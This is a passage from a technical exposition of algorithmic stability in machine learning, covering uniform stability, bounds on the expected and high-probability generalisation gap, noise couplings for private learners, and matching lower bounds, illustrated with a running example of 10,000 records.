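The link is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. When the message points towards $v_S$, the maximum occurs at $S' = S$, because $\kappa$ is too small for the code to affect which term is largest. The link then depends on the code only through $-\kappa\langle c_S, w_{\text{code}}\rangle$, which decreases as $w_{\text{code}}$ moves towards $c_S$, the bad vector for this sample. This move does not increase Feldman's part, which is flat there on the training records. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique, and its code part is $\frac12 c_S$. A fresh record usually has an index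 outside the sample, and on such a record the minimiser's loss is larger than the origin's by a constant.

A private learner cannot output the exact minimiser, and the theorem does not show that every approximate minimiser has high population loss. In every problem, some vectors with empirical loss within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the minimum also have low population loss, and regularisation finds one. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$. When $d$ is comparable to $n, though, a low empirical loss does not by itself guarantee a low population loss, so a proof of the optimal rate has to use how the algorithm arrives at its output.

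## Uniform stability and the expected gap

One way to take account of how an algorithm works is to measure how strongly its output depends on any single training record. If replacing one of the 10,000 people in the running example barely changes the fitted vector's loss on anyone, then the vector's low training loss cannot come from memorising that person. Rogers and Wagner applied this idea in 1978 to nearest-neighbour classifiers, where uniform convergence does not help because the class of possible classifiers is too rich. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) developed it into a general tool by defining uniform stability.

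### The definition

Bousquet and Elisseeff considered deterministic algorithms that ignore the order of the records. They say such an algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if removing any one record from any sample changes the loss on any test record by at most $\beta$. Replacing a record then changes the loss by at most $2\beta$, because removing the differing record from each sample leaves the same records. The converse fails for an algorithm that outputs one fixed vector when $n$ is even and another when $n$ is odd, since replacing a record never changes its output but removing one can change its loss greatly.

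Private algorithms are randomised, so a definition for them has to deal with the algorithm's internal randomness, often called its coins. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, compare expected losses. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, do the same for replacement, and most work on private learning follows their version. An algorithm $A$ is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if, for every pair of neighbouring samples $S$ and $S'$ and every record $z$,

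$$\mathbb{E}_A[\ell(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}_A[\ell(A(S'), z)] \le \gamma.$$

The expectation is only over the algorithm's coins, so the inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring samples $S$ and $S'$ and every test record. Neighbours are defined as in differential privacy. The inequality needs no absolute value because it must also hold with $S$ and $S'$ exchanged.

The table shows four learners with $n = 10{,}000$ on the one-dimensional problem from the lower bound for sampling. In this problem, $w$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, each record $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $-wz$. The last column assumes that both values of $z$ are equally likely.

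| Output | $\gamma$ | Largest change with the coins fixed | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the records | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| One record, chosen at random | 0.0002 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Sign of the sum (empirical minimiser) | 2 | 2 | 0.008 |

### Three related notions

The third learner shows why the placement of the expectation matters. It picks a random position $i$ and outputs $w = z_i$. Replacing one record affects the output only if the learner picks that record's position, which happens with probability $1/n$, so the expected loss changes by at most $2/n$. When the learner does pick that position, however, the loss can change by 2, its whole range. Stability for every fixed choice of coins is therefore much stronger than uniform stability. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, also mention an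 intermediate condition, stability for most choices of the coins, which is useful for statements about a single run.

The fourth learner is stable on average but not uniformly stable. If the sample is almost evenly split, one replacement can flip the sign of the sum and change the loss by 2, so $\gamma = 2$ and the stability bound is vacuous. But an evenly split sample is rare, with probability about 0.008 even when both values are equally likely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) discuss a version of this example, which they take from Kutin and Niyogi, in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. They define average stability as the expected change in the loss on a fresh record when it replaces a training record, with the sample and the fresh record drawn from $P$. For the fourth learner this average is 0.008.

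Argument stability measures the distance between the two outputs instead of the change in loss. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) named it in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, although earlier proofs had used it implicitly. If $\|A(S) - A(S')\| \le a$ for all neighbours and the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, then the loss on any record changes by at most $La$, so the algorithm is uniformly stable with $\gamma = La$. The stability argument so far uses the Lipschitz condition only in this step.

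Uniform stability does not imply argument stability, because the loss may be constant along some directions. Suppose the last feature in the running example is zero for everyone. A learner could then set the first 99 coordinates of $w$ to zero and the last to $y_1/2$, half the label of the first person. Every record then has $\langle w, x\rangle = 0$, so its logistic loss is $\log 2$ whatever the training data, and $\gamma = 0$. Yet replacing the first person can move the output by a distance of 1, the radius of $W$.

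### Why the expected gap is at most $\gamma$

Let $S = (z_1, \ldots, z_n)$ be the sample and let $z'$ be one more independent record from $P$. Let $S^{(i)}$ be $S$ with $z_i$ replaced by $z'$. The proof compares the loss on a record outside the training sample with the loss on a record in it.

Since $z'$ is independent of the sample and the coins, the expected population loss of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}[F(A(S))] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z')].$$

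The expected empirical loss is the average of the terms $\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z_i)]$, in which the test record belongs to the training sample. The $n + 1$ records $z_1, \ldots, z_n, z'$ are independent and have the same distribution, so exchanging the names $z_i$ and $z'$ leaves every expectation unchanged. The exchange turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and $z_i$ into $z'$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S), z_i)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z')].$$

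Averaging over $i$ and subtracting gives an exact formula for the expected gap:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(A(S)) - \hat F_S(A(S))\big] = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S), z') - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z')\big].$$

For any fixed values of all $n + 1$ records, the samples $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ are neighbours, so by uniform stability the expectation of the bracket over the coins is at most $\gamma$. Averaging over the records and over $i$ preserves this bound, so the expected gap is at most $\gamma$. Applying uniform stability with $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ exchanged shows that the gap is also at least $-\gamma$.

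The renaming step goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff, and Hardt and colleagues wrote out the argument for randomised algorithms. Because the formula averages over all positions $i$, the algorithm may treat records differently depending on their order. The right-hand side is the average stability of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, so average stability is equivalent to a small expected gap. Analysts use the stronger uniform notion because they can check it without knowing $P$.

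We can verify the formula directly for the second learner in the table. If the records have mean $\mu$, the average $\bar z$ has expected population loss $-\mu^2$ and expected empirical loss $-\mathbb{E}[\bar z^2] = -\mu^2 - (1 - \mu^2)/n$. The gap is $(1 - \mu^2)/n$, which is at most half of $\gamma = 2/n$.

The renaming is valid only if the records are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a data collector draws a single value, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and copies it 10,000 times. The average of the records is that value, which has empirical loss $-1$ and population loss 0. The gap is therefore 1, although the learner still has $\gamma = 0.0002$. Only the last step of the proof uses the worst-case condition on the samples.

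The proof does not require the loss to be convex or Lipschitz, or the algorithm to be private. The bound also does not depend on the dimension $d$. However, it holds only on average over samples, and bounding the gap for a particular sample takes a different argument.

The formula also shows why the definition must allow an arbitrary test record. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training point. Elisseeff and colleagues show that removing one record changes its error on an independent test record by at most $1/n$ on average. But if the labels are fair coin flips, the classifier makes no errors on its training data and is wrong on half of all new records, so the gap is $1/2$. Stability at an independent test record therefore does not rule out a large gap. The formula uses the loss at $z'$, the record that enters the sample, and the classifier's expected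 error on $z'$ falls from $1/2$ to $0$ when it enters. Uniform stability bounds the change in loss at every $z$, including $z'$.

### Fit against stability

Together with the split of the excess population loss, the bound on the gap gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat w) - F(w^*)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\text{excess empirical loss}\big] + \gamma.$$

Bassily and colleagues base their 2019 analysis of noisy gradient descent on this inequality. In the running example, the optimal rate is about $0.01 + 0.004$. To reach it, a DP-ERM algorithm whose excess empirical loss is of order 0.004 needs $\gamma$ to be at most about 0.01. Since $L = M = 1$, this holds if replacing one person's data moves the fitted vector by at most 1% of the radius of $W$.

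Both terms have to be small. A constant output has $\gamma = 0$ but may fit the data badly, while the exact minimiser can have a $\gamma$ as large as the range of the loss, as it does when the output is the sign of the sum. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a stable algorithm has to differ significantly from the empirical minimiser and accept some training errors.

The one-dimensional problem makes it possible to calculate how far to depart. Let the learner output $k\bar z$, cut off at $-1$ and $1$, where $\bar z$ is the average of the records and $k$ is a number of at least 1. Replacing one record moves $\bar z$ by at most $2/n$, so $\gamma \le 2k/n$. The empirical loss of $w$ is $-w\bar z$ and its minimum is $-|\bar z|$. If the cut-off does not apply, the excess empirical loss is therefore

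$$|\bar z| - k\bar z^2 \le \frac{1}{4k},$$

with equality at $|\bar z| = 1/(2k)$. If the cut-off applies, the learner outputs the exact minimiser and the excess is zero. The expected excess population loss is then at most

$$\frac{1}{4k} + \frac{2k}{n}.$$

With 10,000 records, $k = 1$ gives a bound of $0.25 + 0.0002$, so the learner is extremely stable but may fit poorly. With $k = 1{,}000$, the bound is $0.00025 + 0.2$, and almost all of it comes from instability. The bound is smallest at $k = \sqrt{n/8} \approx 35$, where both terms are about 0.007 and the total is 0.014. For general $n$, the smallest total is $\sqrt{2/n}$, which has the optimal order $1/\sqrt n$. This learner is the regularised minimiser with $\lambda = 1/k$, so a larger $k$ means weaker regularisation.

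Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, observe the same trade-off in regularised minimisation and gradient descent. For both, the best bound on the expected loss comes from a $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, because a smaller $\gamma$ increases the training loss by more than it reduces the gap.

The inequality can be loose. The sign of the sum has $\gamma = 2$, but under a normal approximation its expected excess population loss is at most about 0.0034 for any mean of the records. Uniform convergence explains this low excess loss in one dimension, but not in high dimensions, where Burla and Livni's minimiser fails.

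For bounded losses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some learning rule is stable and has excess empirical loss that tends to zero under every distribution. Their stability condition is slightly weaker than uniform stability because it averages the change in loss over the $n$ positions. They make an arbitrary successful rule stable by running it on only $\sqrt n$ of the records, so that most replacements have no effect. This proves that a stable rule exists, but it wastes data, since the rule uses only 100 of 10,000 records.

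### Two runs with the same noise

For a randomised algorithm, the distance between $A(S)$ and $A(S')$ depends on how one pairs the coins of the two runs. A coupling is a rule for this pairing. Formally, it is a joint distribution of two vectors $U$ and $V$ in which $U$ alone is distributed like $A(S)$ and $V$ alone like $A(S')$. The definition of uniform stability involves only the two separate expectations, so for an $L$-Lipschitz loss every coupling gives a valid bound:

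$$\mathbb{E}_A[\ell(A(S), z)] - \mathbb{E}_A[\ell(A(S'), z)] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(U, z) - \ell(V, z)] \le L\,\mathbb{E}\|U - V\|.$$

The analyst can therefore choose the coupling that keeps the outputs closest together. The coupling is used only in the proof, so nobody has to run the algorithm twice.

Now let $A(S) = f(S) + Z$, where $f$ is deterministic with sensitivity $\Delta$ and the noise $Z$ has the same distribution for every sample. Give both runs the same value of $Z$. The noise then cancels:

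$$\|U - V\| = \|f(S) + Z - f(S') - Z\| = \|f(S) - f(S')\| \le \Delta.$$

The noisy algorithm is at least as argument-stable as $f$, however large the noise, and $\gamma \le L\Delta$ as long as the Lipschitz condition holds at every possible output. If the condition holds only on $W$, the learner can move each noisy vector to the nearest point of $W$. Because $W$ is convex, this projection never increases the distance between two points, so the bound still holds.

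A poor coupling would give a much looser bound on $\gamma$ for the same algorithm. In the earlier example of averaging 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, $\Delta$ was 0.0002 and $\sigma$ was about 0.0012. With shared noise, the two outputs are at most 0.0002 apart. Independent noise would typically put them about $\sigma\sqrt{2d} \approx 0.017$ apart, making the bound on $\gamma$ almost 90 times larger.

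The noise cancels only if it is independent of the data. If an algorithm adds noise $\sigma(S)Z$, where $Z$ has standard normal coordinates and the scale $\sigma(S)$ depends on the sample, a difference of $|\sigma(S) - \sigma(S')|\,\|Z\|$ can remain. In 100 dimensions, $\|Z\|$ is about 10.

The same device works with other kinds of randomness. Elisseeff and colleagues reuse one random draw when they compare an algorithm's results with and without a record, since a new draw would add variation unrelated to the data. Hardt and colleagues compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent that pick the same record positions at every step. In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) treat the distance between two such runs as a random variable and bound it both in expectation and with high probability.

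Noise can make an unstable rule stable. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a deterministic classifier judged by its errors can only have a stability of 0 or 1, because its loss on a record takes no other values. If the stability is 0, the classifier ignores its training data. Randomisation allows values in between, because an expected loss can change gradually. In the one-dimensional problem, let the learner output the sign of $\bar z + Z$, where $Z$ is normal with standard deviation 0.01. Two runs with the same noise disagree only if $Z$ falls in an interval of length 0.0002, which has probability at most 0.008. When they disagree, their losses differ by 2, so $\gamma$ falls from 2 to at most 0.016. The expected excess empirical loss rises from zero to at most 0.0034.

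Differential privacy instead requires the distributions of $A(S)$ and $A(S')$ to be similar enough that the output does not reveal which sample produced it. It does not matter whether two runs with the same noise would end close together, because an observer sees one output and does not know the noise. Bassily and colleagues draw the same distinction between a change in the loss and a change in the output distribution.

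In the averaging example, consider two neighbours whose averages are the full distance $\Delta$ apart. If $\sigma = 0.1\Delta$, an observer who knows both averages can tell from the noisy output which sample the learner used, with almost no chance of error. If $\sigma = 6.18\Delta$, the observer's best guess is right only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The argument stability bound is $\Delta$ in both cases, so adding noise improves privacy and worsens the fit but does not change this bound on the gap.

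This is why stability is a natural starting point for private algorithms. As Feldman and Vondrak (2018) note, adding noise to the output of a uniformly stable learner usually makes it private. The noise has to be scaled to the argument stability, because the sensitivity $\Delta$ is a distance between vectors. The learner that stores the first person's label in an unused coordinate has $\gamma = 0$, but anyone who reads its output learns that label exactly.

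## From the expected gap to a high-probability bound

A learner usually trains on only one sample. Uniform stability keeps the gap below $\gamma$ on average over samples drawn from $P$, but the gap on a particular sample may be much larger, because negative gaps on other samples can offset it. Markov's inequality limits how often a nonnegative quantity exceeds a multiple of its mean, but Feldman and Vondrak point out that it does not apply to the gap, which can be negative.

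The excess population loss is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies to it, but the resulting bound is weak. In the one-dimensional problem of the last section, the best learner had an expected excess of at most 0.014. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of 1.4 for 99% of samples, which is worse than the bound of 1 for a learner that ignores the data.

A more useful bound would hold with probability $1 - \rho$ and grow only with $\log(1/\rho)$. Feldman and Vondrák note that this matters in practice because people often train with several settings and keep the result with the lowest empirical loss. To cover 100 settings with a total failure probability of 0.01, each one needs $\rho = 0.0001$. Markov's inequality then gives a bound 100 times larger than for a single setting, while $\log(1/\rho)$ only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2.

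The leftover term in the split of the excess population loss is at most $\hat F_S(w^*) - F(w^*)$, where $\hat F_S(w^*)$ is an average of $n$ independent losses. If the loss lies between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the leftover term by $B\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\rho$. In the running example, the logistic loss lies between 0.313 and 1.313. Subtracting 0.313 from every loss leaves all gaps unchanged, so we can take $B = 1$, and the leftover term is at most 0.015 on 99% of samples.

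The gap is harder to control. The calculations below use $\rho = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the level of stability that the running example needs.

### The bounded-differences argument

Bousquet and Elisseeff bounded the gap in 2002 with McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality from averages to other functions of independent records. If replacing one record never changes $f(S)$ by more than $c$, then with probability at least $1 - \rho$,

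$$f(S) \le \mathbb{E}[f(S)] + c\,\sqrt{\frac{n\log(1/\rho)}{2}}.$$

Take $f(S)$ to be the gap of a deterministic algorithm. Replacing one record changes the population loss of the output by at most $\gamma$. In the empirical loss, the other $n-1$ records together contribute a change of at most $\gamma$, and the replaced record contributes at most $B/n$. So $c = 2\gamma + B/n$. The expected gap is at most $\gamma$, which gives

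$$F(A(S)) - \hat F_S(A(S)) \le \gamma + \gamma\sqrt{2n\log(1/\rho)} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

(Bousquet and Elisseeff's own constants are larger, because they define stability by removing a record.)

In the example, the middle term is 3.03 and the whole bound is about 3.06, three times the range of the loss. If $\gamma$ is $1/\sqrt n$, more data does not reduce the middle term, which is $\sqrt{2\log(1/\rho)}$ for every $n$. The middle term shrinks as fast as the sampling term only if $\gamma$ is of order $1/n$. In the one-dimensional problem, that much stability came with an excess empirical loss of up to 0.25. Rebalancing fit against this larger stability term gives an excess loss of order $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 here instead of 0.01.

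### Why the factor of √n is avoidable

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, explain where the 2002 argument is wasteful. They write the gap as an average of one term per record. Let $S^{(i)}$ again be the sample with $z_i$ replaced by an independent record $z_i'$, and let

$$g_i(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\big[F(A(S^{(i)})) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z_i)\big].$$

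Here $z_i$ serves as a test record for an output that the algorithm computed without it. These terms have three useful properties:

- Their average differs from the gap by at most $2\gamma$, because putting $z_i$ back changes each of the two losses by at most $\gamma$.
- If the other records are fixed, $g_i$ has mean zero, because $z_i$ is then a fresh record.
- Replacing another record $z_j$ changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.

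The last two properties make different terms nearly uncorrelated. Write $g_i^{(j)}$ for $g_i$ after a replacement of $z_j$. The mean-zero property removes all the cross terms in

$$\mathbb{E}[g_ig_j] = \mathbb{E}\big[(g_i - g_i^{(j)})(g_j - g_j^{(i)})\big],$$

and each factor on the right is at most $2\gamma$ in size, so the covariance is at most $4\gamma^2$. The 2002 argument ignores this. It would give the same bound if all $n$ terms were copies of a single random variable.

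Adding up the covariances bounds the mean square of the average of the $g_i$ by $4\gamma^2 + B^2/n$. The root mean square of the gap is then at most $2\gamma + \sqrt{4\gamma^2 + B^2/n}$, or 0.042 in the example. Feldman and Vondrak introduced this kind of argument in 2018, and their bound of $16\gamma^2 + 2/n$ on the mean square, for $B = 1$, also gives 0.042. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap is at most 0.42 on 99% of samples. This is below the range of the loss, but the bound grows like $1/\sqrt\rho$, and at $\rho = 0.0001$ it is useless again.

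### From √γ to γ log n

The same 2018 paper by Feldman and Vondrak has a bound with a much better dependence on $\rho$. For $B = 1$, the gap is at most

$$8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma + \frac1n\Big)\log(8/\rho)}$$

with probability at least $1-\rho$. Their proof borrows a technique from differential privacy. It imagines many independent samples and uses a private selection rule to pick a run whose gap is close to the largest. The selection is itself stable, so the expected gap of the selected run is small, and this limits how large the largest gap can be.

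A year later Feldman and Vondrák found a simpler proof of a bound of the same order. They divide the sample into blocks of $n'$ records and apply the 2002 bound to one block at a time, with all other records fixed. Ignoring logarithms, this gives $\gamma\sqrt{n'} + B/\sqrt{n'}$, which has its minimum of $2\sqrt{\gamma B}$ at $n' = B/\gamma$. In the example, the best block size is 100 records. For $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$ the bound is of order $n^{-1/4}$, which shrinks too slowly. After rebalancing, the regularised minimiser has an excess loss of order $n^{-1/3}$.

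Their main result in 2019 came from combining smaller blocks with a second step, which subtracts means and clips rare extreme values to reduce the range of the function. Alternating the two steps takes about $\log n$ rounds and gives a gap of order

$$\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\rho) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{n}}.$$

When $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the gap is almost as small as for a learner that ignores its data. The result also proved a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the regularised minimiser has excess population loss of order $\log(n/\rho)/\sqrt n$ with probability $1-\rho$.

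Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and improved the stability term to $\gamma\log n\log(1/\rho)$. They bound moments, $\|X\|_p = (\mathbb{E}|X|^p)^{1/p}$, instead of bounding probabilities directly. Markov's inequality for $|X|^p$ shows that $|X|$ exceeds $e\|X\|_p$ with probability at most $e^{-p}$, so a moment bound at $p = \log(1/\rho)$ gives a bound with failure probability $\rho$. Terms that grow like $\sqrt p$ and $p$ become $\sqrt{\log(1/\rho)}$ and $\log(1/\rho)$ respectively.

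Their proof groups the records into pairs, then fours, then eights, and so on. At each level it averages $g_i$ over more of the records in the group containing record $i$. If the records outside a group are fixed, the changes from one level to the next are independent within the group and partly cancel. Each level adds at most a multiple of $pn\gamma$ to the moment of the sum, and there are $\log_2 n$ levels (rounded up), or 14 for the 10,000 records of the example. The mean-square bound has no $\log_2 n$ factor, so they asked whether the factor was necessary for higher moments.

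### Removing the logarithm

It is not. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for every $p \ge 2$,

$$\big\|F(A(S)) - \hat F_S(A(S))\big\|_p \le 33\,p\gamma + B\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

The stability term of the high-probability bound is therefore of order $\gamma\log(1/\rho)$. The proof has three steps. It does not use the levels and treats all records together.

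**Centring twice.** Let $k_i(z_i)$ be the mean of $g_i$ given $z_i$ alone, and let $h_i = g_i - k_i$. The $k_i$ are independent, so their sum contributes only ordinary sampling error, at most $B\sqrt{2pn}$ in the $p$-th moment. The remainder $h_i$ has mean zero given $z_i$ and also given all the other records, so it contains only interactions between records.

**The sign cube.** Suppose first that every record is a fair random sign $s_i$. Then $h_i = s_iq_i$, where $q_i$ depends only on the other signs. The aim is to show that $\mathbb{E}\exp(t|\sum_i h_i|)$ stays below a constant when $t$ is a small multiple of $1/(n\gamma)$, because this makes the $p$-th moment of the sum at most of order $pn\gamma$. An elementary inequality and McDiarmid's inequality reduce the task to bounding

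$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1 + s_ia_i(s)\big),$$

where $a_i = \pm 2tq_i$ is small and changes little when one sign flips.

This expectation equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map. Draw independent numbers $u_i$ uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, and map a sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th sign is $+1$ if $u_i \le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The map fixes $x$ with probability $\prod_i \frac12(1 + x_ia_i(x))$, and summing over all $2^n$ vectors gives the expectation above. If every $a_i$ were zero, the map would send all vectors to the same vector, which would be its only fixed point. With small $a_i$, two vectors $x$ and $y$ can both be fixed only if $u_i$ lies between $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(y)$ for every $i$ where $x$ and $y$ differ. These intervals are so short that the expected number of fixed points stays below a constant that does not depend on $n$.

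For general records, we draw a second, independent sample $z_1', \ldots, z_n'$ and toss a fair coin for each $i$ to decide whether $z_i$ or $z_i'$ enters the training sample. This leaves the distribution of the training sample unchanged. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coins are random, so the bound for signs applies. Fixing the pairs breaks one of the two centring conditions, but correcting for this adds only another term of order $pn\gamma$.

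In November the same two authors published a different proof in *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026). They write the sum of the $h_i$ in terms of the effects of replacing pairs of records, and bound all pairs at once with a single weighted operator. This proof also covers vectors such as gradients, and it allows a different stability $\gamma_j$ for each position $j$ in the sample, so the root mean square of the $\gamma_j$ replaces their maximum. If an algorithm uses only the first 100 of 10,000 records, with $\gamma_j = 0.1$ for each of them, the root mean square is 0.01. The sampling term also improves, because it depends on the variance of the output's loss on a fresh record instead of on $B$. This variance is small when the population loss is close to zero.

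### The bounds at 10,000 records

With explicit constants, the August theorem bounds the size of the gap by

$$e\left[33\,\gamma\log(e^2/\rho) + B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(e^2/\rho)}{n}}\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\rho$. In the running example the first term is 5.9 and the second is 0.1. The bound is therefore 6.0 for a loss whose range is 1. Choosing $p = \log(1/\rho)$ directly in the moment bound lowers it to 4.2, which is still useless. The table compares the results, using the constants in each theorem or its proof.

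| Stability term | Order if $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$ | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\rho)}$ | constant | 3.1 |
| $\sqrt{\gamma B\log(1/\rho)}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | 2.9 |
| $\gamma\log n\log(n/\rho)$ | $(\log n)^2/\sqrt n$ | 144 |
| $\gamma\log n\log(1/\rho)$ | $(\log n)/\sqrt n$ | 86 |
| $\gamma\log(1/\rho)$ | $1/\sqrt n$ | 6.0 |
| $\gamma/\sqrt\rho$ (Chebyshev) | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.42 |

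At this sample size, the 2002 bound is smaller than the 2026 bound. With $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$, the 2026 bound becomes the smaller one at about 39,000 records, and the August bound drops below 1 at about 360,000. The November bound replaces the constant $33e \approx 90$ with 84, which makes little difference.

Only Chebyshev's inequality gives a useful bound here. We can lower that bound from 0.42 to about 0.25 by applying Chebyshev's inequality only to the interaction terms $h_i$ and Hoeffding's inequality to the $k_i$.

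Logistic regression does not need these bounds. It is a generalised linear model, so the largest gap over all of $W$ is at most 0.02 in expectation. Replacing one record changes this largest gap by at most $B/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the gap of every algorithm by 0.035 on 99% of samples. The figures in the table matter for losses that lack this structure.

### Matching lower bounds

Any bound on the gap needs the sampling term, even for a learner with $\gamma = 0$. For example, if the learner always outputs the same vector, and that vector's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the gap exceeds about 0.012 on 1% of samples of size 10,000.

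For the stability term, Bousquet and colleagues gave an example with fair signs,

$$g_i = Bs_i + \gamma s_i\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

If $T$ is the sum of the signs, the $g_i$ add up to $BT + \gamma(T^2 - n)$. With a probability that shrinks exponentially in $p$, $T$ is of order $\sqrt{pn}$, so the sum is of order $B\sqrt{pn} + pn\gamma$. This matches the moment bound except for the logarithmic factor. But these functions can take values far above $B$, which a loss between 0 and $B$ cannot produce, so the example left open whether a stable learning algorithm could do as badly. Liu and Lu had found such algorithms in 2020, but only for a fixed failure probability.

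The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen settles the question. For every $n$, $B$ and $\gamma$, they construct a learning problem and a deterministic $\gamma$-uniformly stable algorithm such that, for every $p \ge 1$, the gap is at least

$$\frac{1}{256}\min\Big\{B,\ \gamma p + B\sqrt{\frac pn}\Big\}$$

with probability at least $e^{-p}$. For large $n$, each record has a very large number of binary features, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The algorithm counts how often each feature is $+1$ in the sample. When a count exceeds three quarters of $n$, the algorithm lowers the loss on all records with that feature, by $\gamma/2$ for each unit of excess. Replacing one record changes each count by at most 1, so the algorithm is stable.

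There are enough features that one of them passes the threshold with a small but constant probability. At least three quarters of the training records then have the lower loss, compared with half of the population, so the training loss falls below the population loss. Exceeding the threshold by $r$ units produces a gap of order $\gamma r$, until the reduction in loss reaches a cap proportional to $B$. The probability of such an excess falls only exponentially in $r$, which gives the $\gamma\log(1/\rho)$ term in the upper bound.

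Uniform stability alone therefore cannot give better bounds than those from 2026, except in the constants. A particular algorithm may still do much better. The algorithm in the construction is designed to favour features that are overrepresented in its sample, and the lower bound does not show that a regularised minimiser or a private method has gaps this large.

### Randomised algorithms

The theorems so far treat the output as a function of the sample alone, but a private algorithm's output also depends on a random seed. How far the theorems apply to such an algorithm therefore depends on the form of stability it satisfies.

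If the algorithm is stable for every seed, the bound holds for each fixed seed, because fixing the seed makes the algorithm deterministic. It therefore also holds when the sample and seed are both random. Adding data-independent noise to a vector meets this condition, because the earlier bound $\gamma \le L\Delta$ holds for each value of the noise.

Stochastic gradient descent with randomly drawn records is stable for most seeds but not all, because with some seeds it may draw one record many times. Feldman and Vondrák add the probability of such seeds to $\rho$, which introduces a logarithmic factor into the bound. If each of 10,000 steps draws one of 10,000 records, a record appears once on average, and in about 99% of runs no record appears more than eight times.

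A weaker condition is stability in mean square, which requires that, for every test record, the squared change in the loss, averaged over a seed that both runs share, be at most $\gamma^2$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen apply their theorem for vectors to the loss as a function of the seed. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over the sample, the root mean square of the gap over the seeds then satisfies the same kind of bound as a deterministic gap. Bounding the gap for a single run requires a further step, such as applying Chebyshev's inequality over the seeds. Yuan and Li had bounded the average size of the gap under the same condition in 2023, with an extra $\log n$.

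The mean-square value can be much larger than the $\gamma$ in the definition of uniform stability. The learner that outputs one randomly chosen record has $\gamma = 0.0002$, but its mean squared change is $4/n$, so its mean-square stability is $2/\sqrt n = 0.02$.

If only the expected loss is stable, the theorems apply to the gap averaged over the seeds, and a single run can be far from this average. For example, a learner that can assign any loss to any record could toss a coin and give all training records a loss of 0 on heads and 1 on tails, and every other record a loss of $1/2$. The expected loss is $1/2$ on every record, whatever the sample, so $\gamma = 0$. But if a fresh record almost never appears in the sample, every run has a gap of about $1/2$ or $-1/2$. This learner is not private, because its output reveals the training records, and privacy leads to high-probability bounds by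 a separate argument. Stability of the expected loss is enough for a system that answers each query with fresh randomness because, as Feldman and Vondrak note, the random errors in its $n$ answers on the training records largely cancel.

### Faster rates for strongly convex losses

If every loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex, the expected excess population loss of the empirical minimiser is of order $L^2/(\lambda n)$. Markov's inequality then gives a bound of order $L^2/(\lambda\rho n)$ that holds with probability at least $1-\rho$ over the sample. A high-probability bound on the gap has a better dependence on $\rho$ but loses the $1/n$ rate, because its sampling term is of order $1/\sqrt n$ even when $\gamma$ is of order $1/n$.

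To recover the fast rate, compare the loss of the output with that of $w^*$ on the same records. For a vector $w$ with excess population loss $x$, strong convexity gives $\|w - w^*\|^2 \le 2x/\lambda$. By the Lipschitz condition, the difference $\ell(w, z) - \ell(w^*, z)$ then has a variance of at most $2L^2x/\lambda$. The sampling error of this difference shrinks along with the excess loss itself. Leaving out constants and lower-order terms, the excess satisfies

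$$x \le a + \sqrt{ax}, \qquad a = \frac{L^2\log(1/\rho)}{\lambda n},$$

and this forces $x$ to be of order $a$. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy combined this idea with stability in 2021 and obtained the rate with an additional factor of $\log n$.

The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removes that factor as well. With probability at least $1-\rho$, every vector $w$ that an algorithm might output satisfies

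$$F(w) - F(w^*) \le \frac{1310\,L^2\log(e^2/\rho)}{\lambda n} + L\sqrt{\frac{2\Delta_w}{\lambda}},$$

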